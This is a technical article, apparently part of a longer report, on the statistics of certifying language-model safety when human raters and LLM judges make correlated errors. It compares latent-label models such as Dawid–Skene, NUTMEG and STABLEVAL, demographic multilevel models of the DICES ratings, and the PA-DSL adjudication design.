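Researchers do fit the model to two labellers. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine labels from two LLM classifiers. The study took its starting values from 400 human gold-standard labels and used priors that favoured accurate classifiers. The starting values and priors are sensible, but they supply information that the classifiers' labels lack, so the result depends partly on them.

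### Two raters and two sets of prompts

An evaluator with only two raters can add a second set of responses instead of a third rater. Hui and Walter proposed this design in 1980 for two medical tests applied to two populations with different rates of disease. In a safety evaluation, one population could be responses to ordinary prompts and the other responses to adversarial prompts.

Each set gives three free frequencies, six in total. There are also six unknowns, because each set has its own failure rate but each rater's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets. Suppose the two raters from the last example each flag 30% of the adversarial responses. If they miss half of all failures and never raise false alarms, their flags will overlap on 15% of those responses. If they catch every failure and have an FPR of 5.6%, their flags will overlap on 26%.

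The design requires the two failure rates to differ, so splitting one set of prompts at random would not help. It also requires the raters to be equally accurate on both sets, which is harder to guarantee. Adversarial prompts may produce more blatant failures than ordinary ones. Suppose each rater has a TPR of 0.9 on the adversarial set but only 0.6 on the ordinary one, with an FPR of 1% on both. If the true failure rates are 30% and 5%, the design estimates them as 28% and 2.1%. A model exactly at a 5% threshold would appear to fail less than half as often as it does, even though the estimates would fit the observed frequencies perfectly.

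### When agreement looks like accuracy

These calculations depend mainly on conditional independence, the assumption that raters make mistakes independently given the true label. If they do, they will rarely make the same mistake, so frequent agreement means they are usually right. But raters who share a misconception also agree frequently, even when they are wrong.

The next table shows what happens when some responses mislead all three raters. In the first case, each rater flags obvious failures with probability 0.9 and subtle ones with probability 0.1. Half of the failures are of each kind, and the FPR is 1%. In the second case, each rater catches 90% of failures, but a tenth of the safe responses look unsafe, and each rater flags those with probability 0.5. The "fitted" values are what the Dawid–Skene model would give with unlimited data.

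| | Subtle failures | Tempting safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 2% |
| Fitted failure rate | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| True TPR | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Fitted TPR | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| True FPR | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Fitted FPR | 0.014 | 0.006 |

With a threshold of 8%, the evaluator would pass the language model that fails 10% of the time and reject the one that fails 2%. In the first case, the hidden-label model counts almost all of the subtle failures as safe, and the raters appear very accurate because they agree on the remaining responses.

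The evaluator could not detect the problem from the data, because with seven frequencies and seven unknowns, the model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly in both cases. A fourth rater makes a check possible, since there are then 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, but the evidence can be very weak. In the first case, exactly two of four raters would flag 0.54% of responses, whereas the three-rater fit predicts 0.39%. In a sample of 1,000, that is about five responses instead of four.

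The model can also penalise the one rater who is right. In the earlier example of bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner, only one rater in five flagged the dangerous advice. The model would count that flag as a probable false alarm, which would raise the rater's estimated FPR. The model gives more weight to specialists only if they agree with other raters often enough to show their skill.

The meaning of the hidden label is uncertain. The model divides responses into the two groups that best explain the raters' agreements. If most raters react to swearing, the model may separate responses with swearing from those without, and the estimated "failure rate" would then be the share of responses with swearing.

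### Allowing for difficult responses

One remedy is to let responses vary in difficulty. GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, is a 2009 model by Whitehill and colleagues. In its basic form, a rater with ability a labels a response of ease b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ab))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when b is 1, and 55% of the time when b is 0.1. As b approaches zero, the rater's accuracy falls toward 50%, the same as guessing.

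GLAD therefore allows raters to do badly on the same responses, but it limits how badly. Ease is always positive, so a rater with positive ability is never wrong more than half the time, however hard the response. The model can describe responses that confuse raters, but it fits poorly when responses mislead them, as with the subtle failures in the table, which each rater misses 90% of the time.

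For 1,000 responses and three raters, the Dawid–Skene model has seven parameters, while GLAD has 1,004 (a failure rate, three rater abilities and an ease level for each of the 1,000 responses). Only three yes-or-no labels bear directly on each ease level, so the estimates depend heavily on priors.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a model that does allow for misleading items. It divides the error in a label into three parts: the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing lapses such as fatigue. In one illustration, two annotators see the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, and both call it unverifiable. In the model's simplest form, the observed label is the true value plus these errors. Every label for an item then includes the sum of its true value and the error from its difficulty, so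 labels alone can't separate the two. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as adjudication, to tell a safe response from an unsafe one that every annotator misreads.

### Allowing for dependence between raters

Another remedy is to model the dependence directly. In the original three-rater example, two flags out of three gave a probability of 0.86. If the two flags came from two copies of the same LLM judge that always gave identical answers, the second flag would add no information, and the correct probability would be 0.27.

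Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, allow for such overlap with a model from statistical physics. Given the true label, the probability of a set of votes depends on each judge's tendency to flag and on a "coupling" for each pair of judges. A positive coupling makes two judges more likely to flag the same response. The couplings can be the same for safe and unsafe responses or differ between them.

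They prove that ignoring dependence can cause large errors even with an unlimited number of judges. In their extreme example, every judge flags exactly half of the safe responses and half of the unsafe ones, so no single vote carries any information. But the judges vote almost independently on safe responses and tend to vote together on unsafe ones. A method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes, while one that uses the dependence becomes almost perfect as judges are added. A second theorem shows that even when each judge is better than chance, the method that assumes independence still makes a constant share of errors, because it treats wrong votes cast together as overwhelming evidence.

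In experiments with six LLM judges on relevance, toxicity and summarization tasks, Balasubramanian and colleagues report better results than with majority voting and Dawid–Skene. But the theorems compare methods that already know the judges' voting patterns. An evaluator has to estimate those patterns without seeing the true labels, and the couplings add many unknowns:

| Judges | Free frequencies | Unknowns if independent | Unknowns with shared couplings | Unknowns with separate couplings |
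|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 28 | 43 |

With three judges, the labels can't determine any couplings. Five judges could provide just enough frequencies to estimate separate couplings, but none would be left to test the model. Having enough frequencies is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the unknowns are identifiable.

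Grouping dependent labellers requires fewer unknowns. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a version of Dawid–Skene that does this, for example with annotators who had similar training. Egami and Shin suggest grouping LLMs by developer and treating each group's combined answers as one label with several categories. Members of a group can then share any number of errors, as long as there are at least three groups and errors are independent between groups. Six judges in three pairs would have 19 unknowns, compared with 43 for separate couplings. This approach still assumes independence, but only between developers, where it is more plausible.

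### STABLEVAL

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses a hidden-label model to compare AI systems. It estimates the same confusion matrices as Dawid and Skene, with priors to keep the estimates stable when annotators give few labels. It then gives each response its "posterior expected credit", the average of the scores the response might deserve, weighted by how probable each one is. The usual Dawid–Skene procedure instead assigns each response its most probable label.

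Suppose a response could score 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Its expected credit is 0.75, whereas its most probable label would give it a score of 1. If safe responses score 1 and unsafe ones score 0, a system's average credit is one minus its estimated failure rate.

Bonagiri and colleagues wanted system rankings that would not depend on which annotators took part. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the annotators and measured how much each system's rank varied. Lower numbers in the last three columns mean more stable rankings.

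| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators | Systems | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | answers to varied questions | 65 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | abuse in chatbot conversations | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | factual support for summaries | 169 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | summaries of medical research | 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

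STABLEVAL was the most stable method on MT-Bench, where annotators disagreed most. On the two datasets with only two systems to rank, every method was perfectly stable. On MSLR, STABLEVAL was the least stable, which is unsurprising with 78 labels from two annotators. Two annotators are too few to identify the model's parameters, so the estimates there depend on the priors and the starting point.

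The simulation results also contradict Bonagiri and colleagues' statement that STABLEVAL consistently has a lower error than majority voting. With three labels per item, the mean squared error is 0.0057 for STABLEVAL and 0.0048 for majority voting, and STABLEVAL is slightly worse in several other settings too. It does much better when many annotators are adversarial. With 40% of them adversarial, its error is 0.0055, compared with 0.0084 for majority voting. The ordinary Dawid–Skene procedure has the lowest error in every setting, and it is just as stable as STABLEVAL in the simulations that vary the number of labels.

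A stable ranking is also not enough to certify a model. On MT-Bench, all three methods ranked the six systems in the same order, but one system, Vicuna, scored 0.48 by majority vote and 0.62 under STABLEVAL. On ConvAbuse, the average abuse score for the chatbot CarbonBot rose from 0.029 to 0.043. Differences this large could easily move a model across a threshold even when the ranking stays the same.

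Bonagiri and colleagues prove that, with enough responses, STABLEVAL's scores are nearly the same for the full set of annotators and a random subset. The proof assumes that the model is correct and identifiable. They acknowledge that conditional independence may fail if annotators share biases. In that case the scores can be stable but wrong, since any subset of the annotators will have the same biases.

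The method does not control false certification either. It resamples the responses to get a 95% interval for each system's score, but it does so after calculating the credits, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the annotators' error rates. Turning a fitted hidden-label model into a valid threshold test takes further steps.

### Panels of LLM judges

LLM judges can cheaply provide many labels per response, so researchers have begun to use them as the raters in these models. Egami and Shin designed their method for this purpose. They replace conditional independence with a weaker assumption, that the judges' errors are independent among responses with the same true label and the same observed features, which could include length, language, or an embedding (a numerical summary of the text's content). If all judges do worse on long texts, for example, the method can estimate separate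 error rates for long and short ones.

They then convert each judge's label into a corrected one:

(label − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. The corrected label can be negative or greater than 1, but on average it equals the true label. If the error rates are the same for every response, the average corrected label over all responses is (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is the observed-rate formula solved for θ. Egami and Shin combine the corrected labels of at least three judges so that small errors in the estimated TPRs and FPRs affect the result less.

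They tested the method on regression coefficients rather than failure rates. In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, 95% confidence intervals from their method contained the true value 94.8% of the time with three labellers. Intervals based on a majority vote contained it 1.8% of the time. The simulated labellers met the independence assumption by design, so the result shows only that the statistics work when the assumption holds.

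Egami and Shin's test on real data had no such guarantee. Three LLMs labelled whether 1,412 online complaints in China accused officials of wrongdoing. Intervals from Egami and Shin's method contained the value calculated from expert labels 86% of the time, against 15% to 57% for intervals that relied on a single LLM. A method that used 500 expert labels reached 98%. Their method may have fallen short of the intended 95% because the LLMs shared errors. Two of the three were GPT models, although Egami and Shin recommend choosing labellers from different model families.

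Observed features can account for only some shared errors. If no judge knows that two household chemicals are dangerous together, all of them will miss every failure on that subject. The evaluator could estimate error rates for that subject separately, but each judge's TPR would be zero, and so would its FPR if it raised no false alarms. The labels would then give no information about which responses were unsafe.

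Language models often make errors on the same items. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), three models read descriptions of grants to American universities and decided whether each grant was for research. People labelled a sample of 651 descriptions, and all three models differed from the human label on 3.8% of them, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent. Koomullil points out that this doesn't directly test conditional independence, because the figure pools grants with different true labels. If research grants were harder to recognise than other grants, the models would err together more often than expected even if their errors were independent within each class.

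Koomullil also used a hidden-label model to estimate the total value of the research grants from the models' labels alone. The estimate was consistent with human labels from three readers who had adjudicated their disagreements, but not with those from a single reader.

A fitted model's high confidence is not a reliable sign of correctness. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 LLM judges on five benchmarks. The majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of all items, and on 9% to 27% of items in the half of each benchmark where the Dawid–Skene model was most certain.

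Ba and colleagues propose a risk score that also depends on whether judges change their verdicts when the order of the answers or the instructions change. The score lowered the error rate in the safer half to between 6% and 24%. They call the hidden quantity in their model the panel's consensus preference and do not claim that it measures correctness.

An evaluator who makes no assumption about how the judges' errors are related can't learn anything about the failure rate from their votes, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Without such an assumption, the votes could follow the same pattern for safe and unsafe responses, and then any failure rate from 0% to 100% would fit the observed votes. Adding the plausible assumption that unsafe responses get at least as many flags as safe ones doesn't help, because the two patterns could still be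 the same.

The result holds for any number of judges and repeated prompts. Chen and colleagues reject conditional independence because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods. They replace it with outside evidence about the judges' accuracy, such as a validated minimum true positive rate. With this evidence, they get a range for the failure rate instead of a single estimate.

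## Models in which raters disagree for lasting reasons

Suppose ten raters label 1,000 responses and nobody makes a careless mistake. All ten flag the same 20 threatening responses. Two of the raters have a stammer, and they also flag 60 jokes about stammering, which the other eight find harmless. Everyone passes the remaining 920 responses.

A Dawid–Skene model, which assumes one hidden true label per response, fits these labels best with a failure rate of 2%. Under this fit, eight of the raters appear to make no errors. The two raters who stammer have an estimated false positive rate of 6.1%, because they flagged 60 of the 980 responses that the model counts as safe. The model therefore counts their consistent objection as a series of mistakes.

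If three of the ten raters had a stammer, the best-fitting hidden label would instead count the jokes as failures, because three people who always flag the same jokes are unlikely to be making independent mistakes. The estimated failure rate would rise to 8%, and the other seven raters would appear to miss three-quarters of all failures. Recruiting one different rater would move the estimate across a 5% threshold, even though the responses and everyone's opinions stayed the same.

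### A separate label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, assume instead that each response has one correct label per group of annotators. Their Bayesian model describes how the labels arise:

1. Each response gets a label for each group, with all labels equally likely beforehand.
2. Each time an annotator labels a response, chance decides whether they follow their group's label. The probability that they do is the annotator's competence.
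3. An annotator who doesn't follow it draws a label from their own habits, such as nearly always clicking "safe".

Fitting the model estimates each annotator's competence and each group's probable label from the observed labels. In the stammering example, NUTMEG can account for every label without any rater errors. In that fit, the jokes are unsafe for one group and safe for the other, and all ten raters are fully competent.

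To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 500 items and 150 annotators, about a fifth of them in a minority group. The groups held opposite views on some of the items, and annotators sometimes answered at random. Each item received five annotations. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and four other single-truth methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the single-truth model it most resembles.

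Even in these simulations, which follow NUTMEG's own assumptions, the method needs a lot of data for small groups. Five annotations per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 per item gave lower accuracy when it made up 10%. One reason is that many items never reach a minority annotator. If a fifth of annotators are in the minority and each item gets five random annotations, about a third of items have none from the minority. Even 92% accuracy may be too low for a certificate, since 8% of the labels are wrong and the threshold may be 5%.

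The first step of the model also overestimates the failure rate when failures are rare, if it treats all labels as equally likely beforehand. Suppose only 2% of responses are unsafe for a group, and each response is labeled by one member who has a competence of 0.9 and, when guessing, flags half the time. The model then gives each flagged response a 0.95 probability of being unsafe and each passed response a probability of 0.05. These probabilities average 11% over all responses, more than five times the true failure rate. An evaluator would have to replace the equal starting probabilities with an estimated failure rate for each group.

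The same assumption makes two groups disagree by default on half of all two-label items. That may help explain why, in the simulations, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when it was rare and underestimated it when it was common. Ivey and colleagues attribute both errors to stray labels, which have more effect when disagreement is very rare or very common.

NUTMEG was also tested on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. The true group labels were unknown, so the researchers trained classifiers on labels from different methods and compared the predictions with new annotators' ratings. Training on NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, the task closer to safety.

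NUTMEG also depends on groups that the evaluator chooses in advance. If the evaluator grouped the ten raters by age, the two with a stammer might end up in different groups and look incompetent again. Anyone with a sincere minority view within their group has the same problem, because the model allows only one correct label per group. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by how they label, but leave testing this to future work.

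*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fits a separate model to each of the 123 raters of the smaller DICES set instead of grouping them in advance. Each model predicts a rater's safety labels from readable features, such as whether the chatbot asks a follow-up question. This could reveal a shared objection that no demographic category captures. However, the 123 include the 19 raters whom the DICES creators removed for poor work, so some of the models may describe carelessness rather than a safety policy.

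### One set of responses, two failure rates

Once each group has its own labels, the evaluator can calculate a failure rate for each. The table shows the results of the exact binomial test for the stammering example, with α and ζ both at 5%. For 1,000 responses, a model can pass with at most 38 failures.

| | Raters without a stammer | Raters with a stammer |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening responses | 20 failures | 20 failures |
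| Jokes about stammering | 0 failures | 60 failures |
| All other responses | 0 failures | 0 failures |
| Measured failure rate | 2% | 8% |
| Result | certify | do not certify |

A majority vote of all ten raters would give the result in the first column.

An evaluator who certifies the model only if every group's test passes does not need to correct for the number of tests. If at least one group has a failure rate at or above the threshold, that group's test passes with probability at most 5%, so the model is certified with probability at most 5%. However, a model whose failure rate is below the threshold in every group is more likely to be denied certification when there are more tests, because it must pass all of them.

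Issuing a separate certificate for each group that passes is riskier. If a model were exactly at the threshold for ten groups and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 40%.

The table treats each group's labels as known. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from a limited number of raters who also differ from one another.

### A multilevel model of the DICES ratings

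*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) uses a multilevel model to study such differences in the DICES data. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, with rates of 70% among the 23 Black raters and 36% among the 25 white raters.

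The full analysis covers 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. A simplified form of the model is

P(rater i calls conversation j unsafe) = Φ(b·xᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ − c)

Here xᵢ lists the phase of data collection and the rater's race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, and b contains their coefficients. uᵢ is the rater's strictness, vⱼ is the conversation's tendency to be rated "unsafe", and c is a constant. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability. A logistic model uses a similar S-shaped curve. The full model has a second constant to separate "safe" from "unsure".

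The model uses partial pooling, pulling the estimated effects of raters and conversations towards the average, especially when they have few ratings. In a simple version with numerical ratings, it multiplies a rater's average deviation by n/(n + r), where n is the number of ratings and r is the variance within a rater's ratings divided by the variance between raters. If r is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.77 after five ratings and 0.996 after 350. Most DICES raters labelled hundreds of conversations, so pooling barely changes their estimates.

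Homan and colleagues also let the effect of race or ethnicity vary with gender, age, education and phase, and call these combined effects intersectional. The table shows what their coefficients imply for a college-educated rater of average age and typical strictness who is rating a typical conversation from the first phase.

| Group | Men: chance of "unsafe" | Women: chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
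| White | 9% | 13% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| South Asian | 13% | 34% |

Women are stricter than men in two of the groups and more lenient in the third, so a single gender effect would describe none of them well. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. On the scale inside Φ, the effect of being a woman differs from its value for white raters by −0.77 for East Asian raters (95% credible interval −1.46 to −0.08) and by 0.45 for South Asian raters (−0.14 to 1.04). The second interval includes zero.

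The age effect is clearer, at −0.43 with an interval from −0.60 to −0.26, so older raters gave fewer "unsafe" ratings. One passage in the paper states the opposite, but the coefficients, the graph and the discussion all agree on this direction. (The paper also presents its coefficients as odds ratios after exponentiating them. That is correct for a logistic model but not for this one, so the figures here use the original scale.)

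In a separate model that included experts' severity ratings, the chance that an Indigenous woman would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For white women it rose by only 11 percentage points. A group's average strictness can therefore mislead an evaluator who applies it to a different mix of conversations.

Individuals also differ widely. The published figures imply that personal strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.81. A white man one standard deviation stricter than average would have a 29% chance of rating a typical conversation unsafe, compared with 1.5% for one who is one standard deviation more lenient than average. This gap is larger than most differences between groups.

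The model has no term for how a group reacts to a particular conversation. It can represent Black raters as stricter or more lenient in a given phase or at a given severity, but not as objecting to one conversation about lynching. The same limitation would apply to the jokes about stammering. NUTMEG can represent such an objection because it gives every response a label for each group, but it can't represent differences in strictness within a group.

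### Separating interpretation from error

Both models leave open why an individual departs from the group. Chew and colleagues try to separate lasting interpretations from errors. Besides item difficulty, annotators' tendencies and passing lapses, their framework for subjective tasks has a personal truth for each annotator and item:

personal truth = shared interpretation + lasting personal deviation

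An annotator can give a rating that doesn't match their own view, for example by misreading a joke they would have found offensive. Distinguishing such errors from sincere views requires repeat ratings from the same annotator, which DICES lacks, so Homan and colleagues' model leaves both in the unexplained variation.

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to a language task in which four people decided whether one sentence followed from another. The 500 items came with the annotators' written explanations. Two months later, the same four people judged whether the labels and explanations made sense, without knowing whose they were. The table shows how the researchers estimated each component. The standard deviations are on the log-odds scale, and the last one comes from a separate model.

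| Component | Variation used to estimate it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | between items, in how often labels differed from the consensus | 0.74 |
| Annotator's tendencies | between annotators, in how often their labels differed from the consensus | 0.30 |
| Passing lapses | between two ways of scoring the same label | 0.22 |
| Personal interpretation | between pairs of annotators, in how often one accepted the other's labels | 0.48 |

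The estimate for lapses is the least convincing, because its two "trials" are two ways of scoring a label rather than separate attempts to label an item. The first checks whether the label matches the consensus, and the second also considers whether the annotator still accepts the explanation, so the scores can differ for reasons other than tiredness or distraction.

When annotators reviewed their own earlier labels, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of them. This rate varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. On items with more than one acceptable label, annotators departed from the consensus more often but rejected their own labels less often, so they often stood by a view that others did not share.

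Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth or several personal ones. Annotators judge one another's labels, and the test measures where their judgments vary. If most of the variation is between items, some items are hard and a shared truth is reasonable, but personal truths fit better if most of it is between labellers and labeller–judge pairs.

They conclude that personal truths describe this task better, but the results don't match their own criterion. The variance was 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairs and only 0.02 between labellers. The largest component, 1.16, was between judges, which could mean that some people are stricter reviewers. In four of the 16 pairs, a person judged their own labels. If people tend to accept their own reasoning, the pairs would vary somewhat even if everyone shared the same truth.

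The study had only four annotators and a task unrelated to safety, so it can't show which kind of model a safety certificate needs. But an evaluator could still use its design and, before deciding how to model the disagreement, have raters review a sample of their own and others' safety labels.

### Do demographics predict enough to be useful?

A common objection to using demographic groups is that they predict individual judgements poorly. Ivey and colleagues note that in earlier studies, demographics explained little variation in some datasets and much more in others.

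In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted multilevel models to eight datasets, including the larger DICES set. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity significantly improved the fit in six of them but reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average. Cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to a worldwide survey of values, reduced it by 5.08%. Adding a demographic term can therefore be statistically justified and still leave nearly all the variance between raters unexplained.

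This is a serious problem for NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group shares one label. It matters less for a group's failure rate, which depends on how the group divides over each response. In the lynching example, one group split 70 to 30 over a response and another split 36 to 64, even though group membership is a poor guide to any one person's answer. Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such splits are.

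The variance between raters also measures only their general strictness. If raters with a stammer were stricter than others on jokes about stammering but slightly more lenient on everything else, their average strictness could be the same as everyone else's. The demographic term would then be zero, even though the two groups would have different failure rates.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated that, without adequate cultural representation, raters would probably label about 10% of individual items safe even though they are unsafe by some cultural group's standards. The share may be lower in ordinary use, since many of the datasets focus on contentious material, but it could still determine whether a model passes a 5% threshold.

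*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, with many ratings from people of varied backgrounds for 1,000 prompts. It found that demographics were a "crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints". Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual moral values and labelling habits can predict ratings better, but point out that this information is costly to collect. Demographics are therefore more useful for recruiting a varied panel than for deciding what a particular rater's true label is.

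### What small groups can establish

Another objection is that estimates for small groups are very imprecise. The DICES analysis included ten Indigenous raters. In Homan and colleagues' model without intersectional effects, the coefficient for Indigenous raters relative to white raters is 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.44. This corresponds to a 23% chance, with a range from 9% to 45%, that a college-educated Indigenous man of average age and strictness would rate a typical conversation from the first phase "unsafe", compared with 6% for a similar white man.

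Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having so few raters. Personal strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.90 in that model, so the averages for ten Indigenous and 48 white raters have standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.13. Together these give a margin of about 0.61 on either side, which matches the published interval. Asking the same raters to rate thousands more conversations would hardly narrow the interval. With 40 Indigenous raters, the margin would fall to about 0.38.

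Estimating intersectional effects divides small groups even further. Homan and colleagues say education is clearly linked to Indigenous raters' judgements, and report that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were 3.12 times as likely to call content unsafe. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The models contain dozens of such coefficients, and a few would look striking by chance.

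Homan and colleagues recommend larger and more varied panels, with each person rating fewer items if the budget is tight. An evaluator can also partially pool the groups' estimates, much as the model already does for individual raters. The demographic coefficients have only weak priors, so their estimates stay close to each group's data. If true differences between groups had a standard deviation of 0.4, pooling would reduce the Indigenous coefficient from 0.82 to about 0.51, and the chance of an "unsafe" rating from 23% to 14%.

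Pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it makes an unusually strict group look more lenient than its own ratings suggest. If the group really is that strict, pooling makes false certification more likely for the people a separate failure rate is meant to protect.

Language models can't yet replace the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues found that models do not reliably reproduce the judgements of people from different cultures, although fine-tuned models can help find items on which those people are likely to disagree. An evaluator could show more of these items to members of a small group, but would also need their ratings on a random sample of the other items to estimate the group's failure rate.

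## Certifying when the true label is never observed

When raters make mistakes, an evaluator can certify a language model only by adding information that the raters' labels lack. This information can be a random sample of careful reviews, a model of how raters make mistakes, limits on their error rates, or prior beliefs about those rates. Each leads to a different test and supports a different claim. All four assume that each response has one correct label.

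### Adjudicating a random subset

The most direct approach is to have a panel review some of the responses and use its verdicts to correct the rest of the labels. The estimator that Chew and Williams propose, called Partially Adjudicated Design-Based Supervised Learning (PA-DSL), does this with three tiers of labels:

1. An automated classifier, such as an LLM judge, scores every response.
2. Ordinary raters label a random subset. Each response enters it with a known probability π.
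3. Adjudicators review a random part of that subset. Each rated response goes to review with a known probability ρ, which may depend on the raters' labels.

For each response, the evaluator predicts the adjudicators' verdict twice. The prediction g uses only the classifier's score and other known features of the response, and the prediction m also uses the raters' labels. The models that make these predictions are fitted on other responses. Two nested corrections then combine them with the verdict A, which is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe":

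- for a rated response, M = m + (A − m)/ρ if adjudicators reviewed it, and M = m if they didn't
- for any response, Y = g + (M − g)/π if raters labelled it, and Y = g if they didn't

The average of Y over all responses is the estimated failure rate. Suppose g is 0.1, m is 0.6, π is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. If raters never see the response, Y is 0.1. If raters label it but adjudicators don't review it, Y is 5.1. If adjudicators call it unsafe, M is 1.4 and Y is 13.1, and if they call it safe, Y is −6.9. None of these values is a sensible label for a single response, but the errors cancel on average because the responses that raters and adjudicators see are selected at random.

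Poor predictions therefore make the result less precise but do not bias it. Misconceptions shared by the raters do not bias it either, because the raters' labels are used only to predict the verdict, so PA-DSL does not need the Dawid–Skene model's assumption of conditional independence.

Chew and Williams tested PA-DSL on simulated data with 50,000 items, of which raters labelled about 5,000. Adjudicators reviewed about 1,250 of these in two scenarios and 500 in a third, "hard" scenario, where the classifier was weak and the raters were unreliable. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true share of positive items. The last column compares the root mean squared error of PA-DSL with that of an estimate that uses only adjudicated labels.

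| Scenario | Raters' majority treated as truth | Adjudicated labels only | PA-DSL | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 81.7% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 19% |
| Realistic | 57.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% | 12% |
| Hard | 43.4% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 1% |

PA-DSL's headline error reduction of 10% to 17% is for a regression coefficient rather than a share, and it excludes the hard scenario. The adjudication-only method would need roughly 20% to 45% more data to match PA-DSL's precision in the other two scenarios. The reduction was 15% on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks, but the "truth" in that test was itself a Dawid–Skene estimate from a separate panel of crowdworkers.

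The inner correction is essential. When Chew and Williams left it out and relied on the prediction m, coverage for the regression coefficient fell to 65% in the benign scenario and 7% in the hard one.

### Turning PA-DSL into a certificate

Chew and Williams provide an estimate and a standard error for the share of positive items, but no test against a threshold. A one-sided test follows from the same normal approximation. If s is the standard deviation of Y over N responses and ζ is 5%, the evaluator certifies the model when

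average of Y + 1.645·s/√N < α

This test can go wrong when failures are rare. Suppose two raters label 1,000 responses, with no LLM judge involved. At least one rater flags 60 of them, and both pass the other 940. Adjudicators review a random half of the flagged responses and a random tenth of the passed ones, which makes 30 and 94 reviews. They uphold 15 of the 30 flags, so about 3% of all responses are failures that a rater flagged. The rest depends on the 94 reviews of passed responses, each of which stands for ten responses:

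| Failures found among the 94 | Estimated failure rate | Upper limit from the normal approximation | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 4.1% | yes |
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | no |

If the model's true failure rate is exactly 5%, with 3% flagged and 2% passed by both raters, the adjudicators will find no failures among the 94 about 13% of the time. The evaluator would then usually certify the model, so the chance of false certification is well above 5%. When the 94 reviews turn up no failures, the formula sets the failure rate among passed responses to zero, although the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that rate is 3.1%.

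The simulations could not reveal this problem because about 43% of their items were positive. In the hard scenario, some reviewed items were so unlikely to be selected that each represented about 450 others, or 0.9% of the dataset. A single label could therefore change the estimate by about 0.9 percentage points, which hardly matters for a share near 43% but is large relative to a 5% threshold.

Chew and Williams recommend concentrating a limited review budget on items where the raters disagree. In their simulations, these items were 11 times as likely to be reviewed as items where the raters agreed. They also require every item to have some chance of being reviewed. Koomullil found that confidence intervals became too narrow when some texts had almost no chance of being reviewed.

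For a strict threshold, the evaluator should review many responses that every rater passed. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% among them takes 299 reviews with no failures. If that leaves too little budget for anything else, the evaluator can adjudicate a simple random sample and use the exact binomial test. With the 124 reviews from the example, a model can pass at a 5% threshold with at most two failures. The test's error limit holds at any sample size.

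### What adjudication cannot correct

PA-DSL assumes that the adjudicators' verdict is the right label. When Chew and Williams simulated adjudicators who were wrong about 5% of the time, and more often on some items than others, coverage for the regression coefficient fell from 94% to 78%. The damage would be greater for rare failures, because even a few false alarms can outnumber them.

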